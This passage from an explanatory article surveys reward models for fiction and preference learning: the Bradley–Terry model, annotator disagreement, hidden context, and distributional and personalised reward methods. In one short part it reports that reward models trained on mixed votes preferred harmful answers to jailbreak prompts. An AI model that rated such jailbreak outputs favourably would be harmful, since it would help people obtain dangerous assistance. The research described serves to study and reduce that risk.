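On 523 writing prompts, the criteria picked a well-liked story 66.7% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the full model and 54.2% for random choice. On mathematics questions, the criteria picked an accepted answer 50.1% of the time and the full model 56.8%. The two predictors chose different answers to 45% of the mathematics questions. When they differed and only one was right, it was the full model 218 times and the criteria 152 times.

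The paper reports positive regret in 13 of 16 tasks, but three of these, all from peer review, had no groups to choose within, so their regret is just the gap again. Without those three, regret was positive in 10 of 13 tasks and clearly above zero in only three (the votes on stories and the two mathematics tasks). In one task, the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, the full model did much worse than the criteria. It chose a popular entry 50% of the time, against 75% for the criteria, though neither could see the cartoon.

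The researchers then tested both predictors on stories written by models. For each prompt, they pooled 18 generated stories with human ones and had both predictors rank them. The full model's top-ranked story usually placed higher in the criteria's ranking than the criteria's top-ranked story did in the full model's. The criteria tended to favour escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model put more weight on rhythm, subtext and voice. No one read these stories to judge which were better, and the researchers did not train a policy on either score. The experiment shows that the two rewards would push a writer toward different kinds of stories, but not which kind readers would like.

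### Taste, popularity or something else

In all these tests the "right" answer is whatever people chose, and the full model was trained on choices of the same kind. It may have learned to judge quality in ways the criteria don't express, but it may also have learned what makes a text popular for reasons unrelated to quality.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the searches didn't find enough criteria. To estimate what was still missing, Spangher and colleagues adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has overlooked. If *G* is the improvement in AUC from searching and μ is the estimated share of possible criteria that the search hasn't reached, the value of the unfound criteria is about

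*G* · μ / (1 − μ)

For stories, *G* is 0.015 and μ is 0.367, which gives an estimate of 0.009, far less than the gap of 0.127. But this estimate is shaky. The researchers tested it by cutting searches short and comparing the estimate with what the later rounds had found. It was high enough at only 18 of 30 cut-off points according to the appendix, but at all 30 according to the main text.

Borrowing criteria from other search methods made a bigger difference. It raised the result for stories from 0.665 to 0.703 and, with the allowance for unfound criteria, cut the share missed from 43% to 27%. The average over 13 tasks fell from 38% to 21%, and the gap for the BBC's most-read list disappeared. The shares in the table therefore overstate how much of a judgment no list of criteria could capture.

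The researchers also searched for spurious features, which predict the outcome but are not part of quality. They scrambled the words of a text to see whether a criterion still predicted the outcome, compared texts that shared a suspect feature, and had a model judge whether the feature belonged to the writing itself or to how the text was posted or collected. To test the audit, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the audit detected it.

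For stories, Spangher and colleagues listed 70 spurious features, including habits of line spacing, and subtracted their influence from the full model's scores. The model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the criteria. But when they did the same for 13 tasks, the full model stayed ahead in only three: votes on stories, citations, and one task about public comments on regulations. They call this test deliberately conservative. If longer stories really are better on average, removing the effect of length also removes some of what the scores capture about quality, and the criteria's scores were not adjusted for the same features. The test leaves the other ten gaps in doubt but doesn't show that they are spurious. For conference acceptance, the spurious features alone reached an AUC of 0.690, higher than the criteria, and the researchers do not treat that gap as settled.

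Timing is a particular concern for the votes on stories, because the time of posting and the story's position in the thread predict votes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model's AUC from the text. Adjusting for timing cut the gap from 0.097 to 0.037 in one analysis, and comparing only stories with similar positions in the posting order cut it by about 30%.

The large gap for citations may partly reflect the papers' fame. The gap was 0.279 for papers published up to 2019 and 0.088 for those from 2022 onwards. One of the full model's successes was the abstract of a 2017 paper on graph convolutional networks, which was already famous when Llama 3.1 was trained. The judge scored 0.835 on citations when asked for the outcome without being given criteria, and the researchers say they can't rule out memorisation there. They could test for it properly on five other tasks, which had enough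 texts from after Llama's pre-training data ended. On those tasks, the gap was about the same for texts the model could have seen and texts it couldn't.

Disagreement between groups can also look like taste that nobody can explain. One test used posts removed by the moderators of four Reddit communities, which have different rules; one is for horror stories and another for discussing books. With one set of weights for all four, the criteria reached only 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model, an apparent shortfall of 73%. When the researchers fitted the weights for the book forum alone, the same criteria reached 0.837. Most of the apparent gap came from using the same weights for communities that wanted different things. This isn't a general explanation, because separate weights did not help in eight other tasks, including the votes on stories.

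One experiment replaced each story with a 60-word description, written by a model that didn't know how many votes the story had received. The researchers then trained a predictor on the descriptions and the votes. With all 76,867 stories, it reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a predictor trained on the stories themselves. It achieved 77% of the improvement that the full-story predictor made over the criteria. So most of what the criteria missed could be put into words in a description of the particular story. But the researchers couldn't write down a fixed list of how much each quality is worth in every story, and the predictor had to learn that from readers' votes.

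What a full model learns can go out of date. One trained on jokes up to 2018 lost 0.042 of AUC on jokes from 2019 and 2020, and its lead over the criteria shrank from 0.060 to 0.007. The weights on the criteria hardly went out of date. On conference acceptance and BBC articles, the full model kept its advantage.

Spangher and colleagues named the missing component after tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot put into words. They define the component as what their criteria fail to predict, and they argue that it is tacit by ruling out alternatives. They state that they haven't shown it to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it. For stories, the evidence favours a real preference that readers share and a checklist misses, though it is smaller than 43% and mixed with the effects of timing. For citations and conference acceptance, popularity and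 leftover confounding remain serious explanations.

### Three ways to label a good story

Researchers who build reward models for fiction have to decide what counts as the better story, and three recent projects made very different choices.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team and the M-A-P research group, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The team first removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and screened out pairs with large differences in length. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least a point. The correct labels therefore reflect how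 trained readers applied a written standard of creativity.

Four standard reward models, which turn a text directly into a score, chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average. The paper calls this indistinguishable from chance and concludes that such models mostly learn to detect errors. But one of the four reached 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be chance, and another was built for scoring mathematics. Two models also have the same English score as each other in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error in the results. The pairs may not be fully matched for length either, since the lengths of the preferred English texts vary about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

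Reasoning reward models, which write out an analysis of the two texts before giving a verdict, did better. The three tested averaged about 65% over both languages; the paper's headline figure of 81.8% is one model's result in English. General-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and the ones designed to reason at length did no better than the rest, so writing out an analysis evidently isn't enough by itself.

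Fein and colleagues found that reasoning had the opposite effect in LitBench, which treats whichever of two stories got more votes on Reddit's writing forum as the better one. Their best reward model, trained on 43,827 pairs, was 78% accurate, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose judge. When they trained a reward model to write out its reasoning first, using explanations generated by GPT-4.1, accuracy dropped to 72%.

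The different labels may explain part of this contradiction. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators applied a written standard, so a model that reasons in words about creativity and style does something similar. Reddit's readers didn't have to justify their votes, and a plausible explanation written afterwards can support the wrong story. But the two studies also used different models, trained them to reason in different ways, and tested them on different kinds of text, so comparing them can't show whether the labels are responsible.

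The LitBench label depends on which stories one forum's readers happened to see and which of those they enjoyed. Correcting for posting date doesn't remove a well-known author's advantage. As a further check, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. They report that people's choices agreed with the reward model's. Nobody had voted on these stories, so this is useful evidence that the votes reflect more than popularity. However, telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is much easier than choosing between two good ones.

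*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on models for its labels. Each of the 1,133 items in its benchmark has one chosen story and three rejected ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Four language models scored the stories for coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance, and gave each an overall score. When the models' rankings broadly agreed, a majority vote decided the result and people verified it. When the models disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories.

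The best existing model, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time, and several standard reward models did worse than guessing. The team's StoryReward model reached 75.0%. It trained on about 100,000 pairs, of which only about 6,000 compared two human stories by how many people had read them. In about 30,000 pairs, the story assumed to be better was a human original, and the other was a model's deliberately flawed rewrite, for instance with a changed ending. In another 10,000, both stories came from models, and the one assumed to be better came from the model that had seen how the human author continued. The researchers checked each assumption on 20 examples. For most of the remaining pairs, a language model chose the better story.

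StoryReward's 75% score therefore measures agreement with a panel of language models. People had checked the panel's verdicts, but people who see a verdict before judging may be inclined to accept it. A developer could reasonably use this reward to avoid incoherent endings, but it is much weaker evidence about which of two coherent stories a reader would rather finish.

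## Estimating a preference scale from choices

StoryReward and the reward models in LitBench and InstructGPT all learned from comparisons, but a policy trains on scores. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate scores from comparisons.

### From choices to utilities

Suppose each reader sees two wedding toasts, A and B, and picks one. In the model, every toast has a utility, *u*, a single number for how much people like it. A reader's impression of a toast is its utility plus a random error, which covers mood, attention and anything else that varies from one reading to the next. The reader picks whichever toast makes the better impression, so A wins whenever B's error minus A's error is smaller than *u*(A) − *u*(B).

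How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. If they follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, and

P(A chosen over B) = σ( *u*(A) − *u*(B) ), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Equal utilities give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways to reach the same formula. One of them assumes only that odds multiply along a chain, and needs no error terms. Say readers choose A over B 70% of the time and B over a third toast, C, 60% of the time. Those are odds of 7 to 3 (2.33) and 3 to 2 (1.5). Multiplying them gives odds of 3.5 for A over C, so readers should choose A over C about 78% of the time. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into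 addition, so A is 0.85 above B on the scale, B is 0.41 above C, and A is about 1.25 above C.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed errors. His version also predicts 78% for A over C, and the normal and logistic versions rarely differ much in practice. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version soon afterwards to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s made random utility models a standard tool for economists.

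Luce's axiom fails when options are near-copies. If readers split evenly between A and B, and someone adds a version of A with one word changed, the axiom implies that B's share drops from a half to a third. But the readers who preferred B would probably still choose it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that statisticians often keep the axiom anyway because it makes the mathematics tractable.

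With three toasts, a trainer can solve for the utilities directly. A reward model replaces this short list of utilities with a neural network, *r*(*x*, *y*), that computes a score from the prompt and the text, so it can also score a toast nobody has read. For each comparison, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*chosen) − *r*(*x*, *y*rejected) )

If the network gave the chosen toast a 90% chance, the loss is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Each comparison raises the chosen toast's score and lowers the other's in proportion to the probability that the network gave to the other outcome, so surprising choices change the scores most. When 70% of readers choose A, these changes balance at a predicted chance of 70%, because 0.7 × 0.3 upward equals 0.3 × 0.7 downward.

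### When the choices do not fit on a line

Now suppose that readers who compare A with C split 50–50, when the model predicted that 78% would choose A. No set of utilities can match all three results, because the first two imply that A is well above C and the third implies that they are level. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a general test. A scale fits exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons that returns to its starting point. Here, the log odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 1.25.

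Training produces a scale anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that it is the one whose predicted choice rates come closest to the observed ones, measured by KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If equal numbers of readers judge each pair of toasts, the result is a poor compromise:

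| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 60% |
| B over C | 60% | 50% |
| A over C | 50% | 60% |

Every prediction is off by ten points, and B no longer scores higher than C. If the trainer had shown A and C together to almost nobody, the fit would have kept B 0.41 above C. A toast's score therefore depends partly on which pairs the trainer chose to show.

The fitted scores also don't show why the choices didn't fit. One possible reason is that an individual's preferences form a cycle. A reader might prefer A to B because A is funnier, B to C because B is warmer, and C to A because C is shorter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains such cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

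But ten readers with consistent preferences can produce the same figures. Suppose three rank the toasts A, B, C; four rank them C, A, B; two rank them B, A, C; and one ranks them B, C, A. Seven of the ten then prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer A to C. A trainer who asked each reader to rank all three toasts would see that the readers are consistent but have different tastes. A trainer who asked each reader about a single pair would not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator.

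The mismatch could also be due to chance. If the true figure for A over C were 78% and only ten people voted, A would get five votes or fewer about one time in 20. With a thousand votes, chance could not explain the mismatch. Checking this requires the vote counts, which the scores don't include.

Xing adds that an even split may also mean people failed to notice a difference. For example, C might get the story of how the couple met badly wrong, but only a careful reader would catch it. Under the standard model, that split counts as evidence that the toasts are about equally good, and more votes of the same kind won't correct that error.

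Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best option, B the second best and C the worst. A beats each of the others about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because C's faults are easy to see next to B. Most voters choose the better option in every pair, yet the fitted scale puts B first. When all pairs get the same number of votes, the ranking follows total wins, and B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

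Xing measured how far real votes depart from a single scale, using 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. The votes covered 74 pairings of 32 models and excluded ties. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single scale was correct. That much would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008), but a single scale still accounted for nearly all of the variation. Because the votes pool many visitors and prompts, mixed tastes could explain the cycles as well as inattention could, and Xing does not claim to have identified the cause. The result also concerns the average standing of whole models, and choices between three particular toasts might fit a scale much less well.

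### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even when a scale fits the choices perfectly, it has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted choices don't change either. The highest-scoring toast may therefore still be bad. GRPO also uses only the gaps, so it rewards the best of eight bad toasts just as it would the best of eight good ones.

The lack of a fixed zero caused a problem at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to train on difficult prompts, so it selected those whose replies had the lowest average scores. But annotators had only compared replies to the same prompt, so the scores weren't comparable across prompts. Long conversations got lower scores regardless of the quality of the replies,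 and the method picked four times too many role-play and romance prompts. The team switched to selecting prompts whose replies varied most in score, because that variation depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt.

A trainer could set the scale's zero point by letting readers choose an option with a known meaning, such as no toast at all. A toast that scored below that option would be worse than no toast. Ratings also help, since a reader can give both toasts one star. Lambert reports in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that nearly everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and stores any ratings separately.

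The size of a gap is also ambiguous. A 70% majority for A could come from readers who all lean slightly towards it and would each pick it seven times in ten, or from a group in which 70% love A and the other 30% hate it. In both cases, A scores 0.85 higher than B. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two groups, because readers in the first would repeat their choice only 58% of the time, while those in the second would always repeat it.

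Because utilities are measured relative to the random error in choices, agreement on something trivial can count for more than strong feeling about something important. Suppose 99% of readers prefer a wedding toast without a spelling mistake, though none of them much minds it, and 70% prefer a toast that leaves out the bride's former boyfriend, and would be horrified to hear about him. The utility gap is 4.6 for the spelling and 0.85 for the boyfriend, so fixing the spelling raises the policy's reward more than five times as much as leaving him out.

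*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* connects this to voting theory. Pooling comparisons from many annotators is equivalent to a Borda count, in which each voter's ballot gives an option points according to its rank. The count reflects how many rivals an option beats on each ballot but not by how much. Some developers also ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is. According to Lambert, annotators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale, but that detail is lost when the trainer reduces each rating to a winner and a loser.

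### Accuracy without a correct answer

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it picks the output that a person chose. If 70% of people prefer A, a model that always picks A will match 70% of the votes. No model given only the two toasts can do better, though one also given information about the voter might. Over many pairs, the highest possible score is the average size of the majority. For the three toasts, with majorities of 70%, 60% and 50%, a perfect reward model would score 60%.

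In a real dataset, the best possible accuracy at predicting one annotator's choice depends on how disagreements are spread across pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 73%. If they split in the same ratio on every pair, it would be 84%. Without knowing how the disagreements are spread, we can't tell whether an accuracy of 72% is near the maximum or well below it.

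Accuracy also ignores confidence. A model that gives A a 51% chance of being chosen gets the same accuracy as one that gives it 99%. The training loss does depend on confidence. If 70% of readers choose A, predicting 70% gives an average loss of 0.61, while predicting 99% gives 1.39. Confidence matters when the model is used as a reward, because the policy learns from the size of the gap between two responses' scores as well as from which score is higher.

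Nie and colleagues tested how disagreement among annotators affects these measurements. Three annotators independently compared pairs of chatbot replies from real users' conversations and chose the more engaging reply in each pair. The researchers then made three training sets, one with only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, one with all three labels for every pair, and one with a single randomly chosen label per pair. They trained two kinds of reward model, one that scores each reply separately and one that reads both replies together and picks the better one. They tested the models using either one random label per pair or only unanimous pairs.

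| Training labels | Separate scores, single labels | Separate scores, unanimous pairs | Joint reading, single labels | Joint reading, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On unanimous pairs, training improved accuracy by about four points for separate scoring and five to six for joint reading. On single labels, the separate-scoring model hardly improved, while the joint model gained 1.5 to 2.4 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy to show whether a reward model has improved, but that conclusion is too strong for the joint model. Smaller gains are expected on single labels because that test mixes unanimous pairs with pairs that split the annotators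 two to one. On the split pairs, even a model that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen annotator's label only two-thirds of the time.

Some annotators who disagreed probably made mistakes, but attentive people can also differ on whether a reply is engaging, so not all of the disagreement is noise. A test restricted to unanimous pairs measures how well the model predicts choices that everyone agrees on, but not choices where tastes differ.

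Training only on unanimous pairs didn't help either. Models trained on one random label per pair did about as well on the unanimous test. Nie and colleagues warn that this may not hold for factual tasks, where requiring stricter agreement could still be worthwhile.

Keeping only unanimous votes also distorts the scale. Suppose 70% of people prefer toast A to toast B, and a trainer asks three people to choose. All three choose A with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and all three choose B with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the trainer keeps only these unanimous cases, A wins 93% of them, and B's share falls from 30% to 7%. The gap between the toasts triples from 0.85 to 2.54, and the gap for every other pair triples too. This has the same effect on the best policy as cutting the drift penalty β to a third. A trainer who removed split votes to get cleaner data would therefore push the policy much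 harder towards the majority's taste.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

So far we have treated utilities as real quantities that choices reveal imperfectly. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Slovic later argued that people often have no existing ranking and, when asked, construct a preference from whatever seems relevant at that moment.

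*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the data that developers train on. It identifies 683 cases in one dataset where the same person rated two identical or nearly identical chatbot exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, which contains ratings of how harmful requests were, 17% of repeat ratings differed by more than 30 points when only the wording of the request had changed.

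Averaging might not remove these inconsistencies. In the harm data, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. But part of that difference may arise because annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ratings out of 100 also leave more room for drift than choices between two outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

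A separate objection is that even a perfectly stable choice may not show what someone prefers. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things. The brother might pick the gentler toast out of duty to his grandmother, even though he likes the other one more. In the Bradley–Terry model, "utility" is only a number that summarises choices, although the economists' word suggests a measure of welfare.

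Defenders of the model can accept all of this and reply that predicting choices doesn't require annotators to have settled preferences. The model already treats each choice as partly random. If an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can learn that pattern, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. They object when the variation follows something the model should ignore. If readers favour whichever toast appears on the left, giving the model the positions will improve its predictions of their votes without giving it any more information about the toasts. The reply is therefore strongest when the trainer has varied the order and wording and found that the choices remain stable.

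*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* frames the current dispute as one about how widely a developer may apply a learned scale. It argues that annotators mostly judge whether an output meets a standard, such as following the instructions, rather than report what they want for themselves, so their comparisons are evidence about the standard. On this view, a reward model can be useful even if nobody has the utility function it seems to describe.

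A single scale also assumes that people can always trade one value against another, which the paper denies. Sometimes a person prefers neither option but doesn't find them equally good. Suppose people split evenly between two job offers, one with a high salary abroad and one near their parents. If the offers were equal on a scale, a slightly higher salary abroad would lead most people to choose that job. If people have no settled rate of exchange between money and family, they may stay split after the raise, and no pair of utilities can represent that.

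The paper accepts scalar rewards for narrow tasks in which people readily make such trade-offs, like shopping for groceries, planning a trip and getting help with math homework. Choosing a toast seems to be one of these tasks, since most people can weigh a better joke against an extra minute. Advice on which job to take doesn't seem to be, and an assistant that has learned one way of making the trade-offs from thousands of annotators would apply it to someone who hasn't yet decided how to make them.

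## Modelling hidden differences between people

People make such trade-offs differently. The votes used to train a reward model usually come with no record of who cast them, so the differences between voters are hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context to also include passing errors of judgment, the day of the week, and instructions that differ between groups of annotators. It shows that in each case standard training uses Borda count to combine judgments made on different grounds into a single scale.

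### The voting rule inside a single scale

Suppose 55% of readers rank three wedding toasts A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Each toast wins these shares of its comparisons:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

B wins the largest share of its comparisons and so has the highest Borda count, even though most readers put A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted utilities rank the options in the order of their Borda counts. The proof assumes that every pair gets equally many votes, that there are enough votes to rule out chance, and that the reward model can give any option any score. Here the fitted scale puts B 0.53 above A, which predicts that 63% of readers will choose B over A, but 55% choose A.

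B may still be the right toast to train towards. No reader ranks it last, while 45% rank A last. If each step down a ranking lowers every reader's utility by the same amount, B also has the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that the two orders agree if the hidden differences add the same pattern of random variation to every option.

But if readers had seen only A and B, A would have won by 55 to 45. Adding C, which everyone likes less than B, changed the winner. This gives the readers who prefer A a reason to lie. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. Paid annotators may not care enough to lie, but users with strong views about how a chatbot should discuss abortion might.

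The rule does most harm when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to the others, who find it annoying. Including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but answers that include it lose 80% of their comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

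Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Average utility also isn't always the better target. They warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, because the people who hold them aren't always in need, as a low-income student seeking a grant would be.

### Giving each answer a spread of utilities

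A developer who can't tell voters apart can at least find out where they disagree. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one number. The simpler version outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts choices with

P(*a* chosen over *b*) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If *a* leads by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 0.5, *a* should win 92% of the time. If *a*'s standard deviation is 3 instead, the same lead gives it only 63%. Another version assigns probabilities to a row of fixed utility values, so it can represent an answer that people either love or hate.

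Anonymous votes can reveal a spread in how people value an answer. If half the voters love an answer and half hate it, it wins about half its comparisons whether its opponents are good or poor. A single score can't reproduce that pattern, since it predicts more wins against weaker opponents. Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation that the method finds such divisive answers.

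They also tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The share of variation in utility explained by the text itself, called *r*², was 0.89 for the helpfulness votes and 0.77 for the harmlessness votes, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value revealed the conflict even though the model had no information about which instruction each annotator had followed.

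The best-known experiment in the 2023 paper tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined votes preferred the harmful answer for about a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The distributional models did slightly worse when the researchers ranked answers by average score. When the researchers instead used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, the better distributional model preferred the harmful answer for 13% of the prompts, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

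Scoring near the bottom of the range protects people from answers that some of them would hate. But when the range is calculated from an average and a standard deviation, an answer that a minority loves gets the same wide range and penalty as one that a minority hates. The Pell Grant information could therefore lose again. A wide range is more useful as a sign that a developer should check why people disagree about the answer.

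### Inferring a person's preferences from a few choices

A range also doesn't show which voters are on which side. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) try to work that out from a few of each person's choices. Their method requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but no information about who that person is.

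Suppose a user has compared four pairs of answers and picked the shorter one each time. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A second network, the encoder, combines the four comparisons into a probability distribution over a latent vector *z*, a short list of numbers that represents whatever distinguishes this person from others. The distribution is a bell curve in several dimensions, wide if the choices give little information about the person and narrow if they give a lot. The system draws a *z* from this distribution and feeds it to the reward model along with a prompt *x* and a new answer *y*. The reward is *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*), so the same answer can score differently for two people. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two answers' scores for the same person into a predicted choice.

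Nobody labels the right *z* for anyone, so the encoder and the reward model have to learn together from the choices. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each person's choices *d*, averaged over every possible *z*, but that average is too expensive to compute. Training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

log *p*(*d*) ≥ E[ log *p*(*d*|*z*) ] − KL( *q*(*z*|*d*) ‖ *p*(*z*) )

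Here *q* is the encoder's distribution, *p*(*z*) is a standard bell curve fixed in advance, and E averages over draws from *q*. The first term is higher when *z* helps predict the person's choices. The second penalises *q* for moving away from the standard curve, so the encoder represents someone as unusual only when that improves the predictions by more than the penalty.

A policy can then train on rewards for many values of *z* and receive the right value for each user. But comparisons don't determine the scale of rewards, and Poddar and colleagues found that it varied widely with *z*. They replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would choose the answer over others in the data. This average is again a Borda count, but within one user's preferences.

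In the simplest language experiment, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. On the comparisons that divided them, a single scale predicted 63% of choices, distributional learning predicted 71%, and the variational model predicted all of them. In a harder test, one simulated user always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one. The variational model was 75% accurate, while both alternatives were about 50% accurate. With four simulated users, each following a different criterion, the variational model was 61% accurate and the single scale was 53% accurate.

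The low scores for the single scale partly reflect the experiment's design, because the researchers removed comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed, which are the ones a shared reward can predict. The simulated users also followed their criteria consistently. The variational model still did better than the others when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices that the encoder read, but real people can be inconsistent in less random ways.

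The method can also fail without any obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that on data with varied prompts and two or four types of user, the encoder sometimes placed everyone in the same cluster. In this failure, which statisticians call posterior collapse, the reward model learned to ignore a noisy *z* because it could predict many choices from the text alone, and it went back to scoring responses on a single scale for all users.

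Kim and Kim check for collapse by reversing all of a person's choices to create an imaginary opposite. A working encoder should place the two on opposite sides of zero with equal uncertainty, whereas a collapsed one gives them nearly the same *z*. Kim and Kim also add a training objective based on this check, which pushes opposites apart, and report less collapse and better predictions.

### Keeping several policies

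A developer could also stop looking for one best policy. In the toast example, every reader prefers B to C, so there is no reason to keep C. But 55% of readers are better off with A, and the rest with B. Economists call A and B Pareto-optimal because no alternative would make one reader better off without making another worse off.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) searches for a set of such policies or reward functions. It treats each recorded choice as a test that a candidate passes by ranking the preferred option higher. Lexicase selection shuffles the tests and keeps only the candidates that pass the first one, then drops those that fail the second, and so on until one candidate remains. If every remaining candidate fails a test, they all go through to the next. A new shuffle puts different people's choices first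 and can produce a different winner. The method then makes small random changes to the winners and repeats the process.

They prove that with noiseless votes, each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal, so a complete search would find it without knowing who belongs to which group. A new user can then make a few choices, which the system uses to select the best-fitting candidate.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that distributional learning loses information that a set of policies keeps. Suppose an assistant answers two questions, and each answer pleases half the users. The same half might dislike both answers, leaving those users with no good answer, or different halves might dislike them, so that everyone gets one good answer. The ranges of utility are identical in both cases, but a set of complete reward functions can represent the difference.

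On the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness votes, the average of their reward functions scored the harmful answer higher on 17.6% of jailbreak prompts, a lower rate than with a single scale. Cautious scoring reduced this to 15%, close to the best distributional result. For language models, they changed only the reward model's last layer. The random search doesn't use gradients, which normally make neural network training efficient.

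Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that every group would accept the result. Toast A is Pareto optimal even though 45% of readers rank it last. This is acceptable for developers who serve each person a separate policy, but those who need one policy for everybody still have to choose one.

### Personal rewards from shared ingredients

Most of the methods that followed describe a person with a few weights. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small set of basic reward functions φ from everyone's choices, then give person *i* a personal mixture:

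*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *w*ᵢ₁ φ₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ᵢₖ φₖ(*x*, *y*)

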